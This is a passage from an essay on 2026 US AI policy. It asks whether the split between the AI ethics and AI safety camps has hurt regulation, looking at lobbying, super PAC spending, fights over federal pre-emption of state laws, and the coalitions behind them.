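The wording about breaking into other systems clearly comes from that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the four layers mentions discrimination, privacy, workers or children. The safety side also got little. The layers don't specify when a company must stop training a model, and they don't require it to publish what its auditors find. The government will not appoint the auditors, and there is no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

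On 3 December the White House added deadlines. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time could therefore spend the first month checking a company's controls before minimum standards are agreed.

People in both camps, including Timnit Gebru and David Robinson, objected to leaving the companies to supervise themselves. Secrecy had been an issue even before the signing. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework that officials were using to review frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). His administration had kept the framework confidential.

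The panic about superintelligence that September probably doesn't explain why the Accord leaves out discrimination, because an earlier agreement included it when catastrophe was also in the news. In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, seven companies voluntarily promised President Biden that they would test their models for biological and cyber dangers. They also promised to give priority to research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy", as quoted by Common Dreams. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this agreement and the Accord, and the biggest change between the two was the president.

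The companies could still have raised discrimination themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, and the Accord doesn't prevent them from adding a test for it.

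## Does the quarrel weaken the case for regulation?

Shakeel Hashim argues that technology companies profit when the ethics and safety camps fight. His argument depends on three assumptions: that companies oppose regulation, that a united coalition would win more of it, and that the quarrel keeps the camps from uniting. He made the argument in May 2024, before most of the joint campaigns that could test it. Since then, groups from both camps have signed the same letters, opposed the same bills and found unlikely allies.

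### Lobbyists and election money

Most large AI companies resist binding rules, and they meet lawmakers far more often than their critics do. According to Transformer, Corporate Europe Observatory found that members of the European Parliament held two-thirds of their 2023 meetings about AI with companies and trade associations. For senior officials at the European Commission, the figure was 84 of 97 meetings. In Washington, Hashim counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta in May 2024, and an IBM lobbyist said his company had about ten.

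Access does not guarantee results, since the EU passed the AI Act despite those meetings. In spring 2024 a trade association appeared to have led a successful campaign to defeat an AI bill in Connecticut. Two years later the state passed a broad AI law, although another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked the governor to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

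The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the network's funds at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation, and that two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. By September 2026, Public First's network had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

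NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for the two main networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

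Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on the June primary of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, but he still lost. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

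In these races AI companies and their founders were fighting each other as much as their critics. They were also divided internally. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested about the group's part in Bores's defeat. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have mostly avoided taking sides in public, and The Standard describes them as experienced at talking about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. Most AI companies oppose regulation, but one of the richest has put about $40 million into the campaign for it.

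Safety money also helped people who care about present harms. Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on catastrophic risk, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Both won seats in the House. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the same network spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a progressive challenger. A progressive might reasonably conclude that safety donors are unreliable allies.

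The campaign against Bores is the closest thing to an example of divide and rule. He once worked for Palantir, a data company that sells surveillance technology to the US immigration agency. Spitfire News reports that attack advertisements accused him of profiting from that technology, and that one of Palantir's founders helped to pay for them. Bores says he left because of the immigration work. Opponents of AI regulation were thus using a standard concern of AI ethics against a politician known for AI safety. But they did not need a quarrel between researchers to do this, since any embarrassing fact about his career would have worked.

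### Who pays for advice to Congress?

Safety donors have paid for influence in Washington too. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and government departments. Some worked for the senators and committees most involved in writing AI rules. Critics told Politico that these advisers were drawing attention to remote catastrophes and licensing rules that could protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had personal ties to those companies. NPR notes that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and now works there.

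Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what policies to support and that they worked for the offices that had taken them on. Open Philanthropy said it played no part in placing them. Both statements could be true and the programme could still have affected policy, because an adviser who already worries about catastrophe does not need to be told to bring it up. But arrangements like this are common in Congress. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

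Donor-funded advice was part of a larger effort in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and this created a supply of staff for AI companies, think tanks and the government. Yet Congress still has not passed a law on frontier models, so if these advisers captured anything, it was discussion in some offices rather than legislation.

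### The fight over state laws

The best evidence of what the camps can do together is their fight against pre-emption, a national law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The provision threatened both camps because it would have covered Colorado's law on discrimination and any state law on catastrophic risk. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is usually on the ethics side, testified against it in the House that month. Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times in June. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

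The margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Many senators who had supported the ban, including its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew it would fail. Support for the ban had begun to collapse when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise that she thought did too little to protect children and musicians. Ethics and safety groups also had a lot of help from Republican governors and dozens of state attorneys general, who had objected to the ban.

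Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach it to a defence bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress dated 28 January, supported a temporary ban on such laws. CCIA estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion was extra tax revenue that its own economist expected from faster adoption of AI.

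The groups on the other side worked together more closely than the public quarrel suggests. In spring 2026 about 40 organisations asked Congress to protect workers and to treat national rules as a minimum that states could exceed. The signatories listed in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, the research institute Data & Society and several large unions, as well as two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, added its name to the letter to Congress after it was sent.

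Tech Oversight Project (2026) organised a second letter, sent on 21 May to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The signatories urged her to withdraw from negotiations with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, over a bill that would override some state laws. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute signed it alongside the consumer group Public Citizen, a teachers' union and TechTonic Justice, which works on the harm that automated decisions do to poor people.

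### An offer that could have split them

On 4 June Trahan and Obernolte published a draft that gave each camp something different. It would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and let independent auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI models. The draft did not address algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes or the effects of AI on young people's mental health, although states could still apply their own civil rights laws and regulate how people use AI.

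This draft was well suited to dividing the camps. A safety group could get compulsory audits, which no state had in force, while the main losses would be to state laws that other groups had backed. An ethics group would get very little. There is no evidence that Trahan and Obernolte intended this, but the draft was a good test of whether safety groups would accept a deal that hurt their allies.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an important safety group, praised the draft federal AI bill for its bipartisan support but opposed its pre-emption clause because the clause would remove states' own protections against advanced AI. Public Citizen called the whole draft disastrous. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* reports both reactions. Two weeks later, more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the bill, according to Demand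 Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

The sponsors then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed its restrictions on states. This divided the critics, but not between the ethics and safety camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the safety side, gave the bill a mixed response in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, now supported the bill because states would keep their authority over privacy and child safety, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

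On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change, which would let any state law stand if it protected people more than the national one. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, New York's 72-hour limit would stand, but another state's 30-day limit would be overridden. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

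The joint letters may have helped bring this about, but the election probably mattered more. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, so Trahan no longer needs a Republican partner to get a bill through the House. Some conservatives had never liked pre-emption either. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" when the draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

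### Stopping a law and passing one

In all of these joint victories, the two sides blocked proposals that would have weakened regulation. Stopping a bill requires much less agreement than writing one. A union that wants limits on workplace surveillance and a safety group that wants audits of frontier models can both oppose a ban on state laws without discussing anything else. To pass a law together, they would have to agree on what goes in it and what to give up when a senator asks for concessions.

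Ethics and safety groups would also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 seats there and at least 259 in the House. Even if the two sides agreed on everything and persuaded every Democrat, they would be four senators short. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

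Some rules might attract them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But companies are prepared to accept those rules. A united coalition would have to win something stronger to prove Hashim right, and so far nobody has done that in Congress.

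### From one sentence to thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute has tried hardest to build a coalition that includes Republicans. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures within days, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. The group was broad, but the demand it agreed on came entirely from the safety side.

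The institute's next project covered much more. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) describes how about 90 people, including church leaders and union officials, met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming. In March they published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles. Several concern superintelligence and off-switches. Others would give people control over their data, stop companies from using AI to avoid legal responsibility, and require them to test chatbots for effects on mental health.

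Yoshua Bengio and Meredith Whittaker were among those who endorsed the document, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Whittaker had called existential risk a ghost story, yet she signed a document that would prohibit a race to superintelligence. Signing did not require her to change her mind, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy loses nothing by agreeing to ban it and gains allies on privacy and corporate power.

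On 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the institute brought many of the same people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) reports that the speakers included religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attacked the industry's oligarchs. Sanders also asked Trump to make a deal with China. Just afterwards, Bannon demanded that the United States expel Chinese-owned companies and stop training Chinese students in technology, and an awkward silence followed, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

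After the assembly, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Their announcement, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes both men as worried about rogue AI and the executives who control the technology. Neither the ban nor the pause has become law.

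### A second assembly

Five weeks later, on 19 October, the AI Now Institute held its own event in New York, the People's AI Assembly, with More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers workers. The speakers included New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani; Lina Khan, formerly the country's chief competition regulator; and the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy. According to coverage collected on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Mamdani said that the national government had abdicated its responsibility for AI, and he backed a large expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

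Coda Story, a news site, headlined its report on the New York assembly "Who will get to define the danger?" This is a sensible question to ask about any coalition. In Washington the Future of Life Institute had chosen the theme of keeping humans in control. In New York the hosts put more emphasis on who owns the technology and who pays for it. They also disagreed with the safety camp about the facts, which joint events would not settle. In November AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told Wired that some safety concerns were real but that claims about extinction were unsubstantiated.

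There is little sign that holding two assemblies did any harm. Sanders also wants a moratorium on data centres, and both host institutes had opposed federal attempts to override state laws. A politician who attended both would have heard two accounts of why AI companies need strict regulation, and might have found two more persuasive than one. The division would do harm if the two groups later asked for incompatible laws or refused to support each other's proposals.

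### Has the quarrel ever killed a bill?

No bill is known to have failed because AI ethics and AI safety groups took opposite sides. California's SB 1047 comes closest, since Newsom's complaint about smaller models could have come from an ethics researcher. But he had other reasons for his veto, and groups from outside the safety field had asked him to sign, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Colorado repealed its law on discrimination under pressure from businesses and the federal government, and nobody in the safety camp campaigned for the repeal.

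Disagreements among advocates can weaken a bill. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make social networks protect children from certain harms, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but never got a vote in the House. Parents' groups supported it, while civil liberties groups feared that officials would use it to censor information for gay and transgender teenagers. Republican leaders in the House could cite those fears along with the industry's objections. But this split was over free speech, and most people on either side had no position on superintelligence.

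The quarrel may have weakened the case for regulation even though no bill is known to have failed because of it. A legislator who expects the camps to fight may never draft a bill, and a staff member who hears contradictory advice may drop a clause. Neither would leave much trace. The low rate of joint research could also matter, because a group that never works with the other camp has less chance to discover which rules would satisfy both. Still, lawmakers have considered thousands of AI bills since 2023, and if the quarrel were a major obstacle, at least one sponsor would probably have blamed it in public.

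### The case for a common front, and the case against

The best argument for uniting the two camps is that their concerns often require the same remedy. A veteran peace campaigner argues in Common Dreams that AI worsens existing injustices by giving governments new means of surveillance and employers more power over workers. He adds that the race for superintelligence could make every other victory impossible to keep. He also asks whom an aligned system would be aligned with, since one that perfectly obeyed a dictator would not help the dictator's subjects. Advanced AI depends on data centres, which need land, water and electricity, so a town that refuses one to protect its water supply has some power over the companies that worry safety researchers.

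One objection is that whoever pays for a coalition tends to decide what it asks for. The Future of Life Institute convened the New Orleans meeting and was spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign. The resulting declaration has 33 principles, including one on AI companions and one on legal personhood for machines, but none mentions discrimination or bias. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the declaration but in its own supplement warned of discriminatory outcomes and called for protecting workers' civil rights.

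The coalition's wish to attract Republicans, rather than the institute's money, may explain this gap. Many conservatives distrust discrimination law, as the record in the states shows, and a principle on racial bias might have driven them away. If so, the ethics side would lose its central concern even if every safety researcher cared about bias. A civil rights group has to decide whether the votes it might gain on privacy and liability justify leaving out racial bias.

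Broad alliances can also hide disagreements about what a law would do. A Spitfire News journalist attended a Manhattan town hall held by Humans First, a campaign group with organisers from the socialist left and the Trump movement. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. The group was also promoting a Florida bill that would require parental permission before children could use companion chatbots. Enforcing it would probably require companies to check everybody's age, which could mean collecting identity documents from adults. The journalist added that once Democrats have helped to pass these laws, people on the left seldom have a say in how Republican officials enforce them.

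AI companies are also involved in the campaign for regulation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed the Pro-Human declaration, which says that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Anthropic's donations make Public First a serious rival to Leading the Future, but the network depends on Anthropic for half its money and will find it awkward to support a bill that would hurt the company. Humans First asks politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic. But the group started inside the Center for AI Safety, which critics have accused of providing a smokescreen for the largest companies. The centre disputes this.

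Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, suggests that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would let each camp campaign where it has the best chance, without a common programme. But victims of discrimination in states that refused to act would have no new protection, which is why the unions and civil rights groups asked Congress for a national minimum standard.

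The letter to Trahan avoided most of these difficulties by making a single request, so its signatories did not have to agree about extinction or other issues. They included Greenpeace USA and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a conservative-leaning group that campaigns against pornography.
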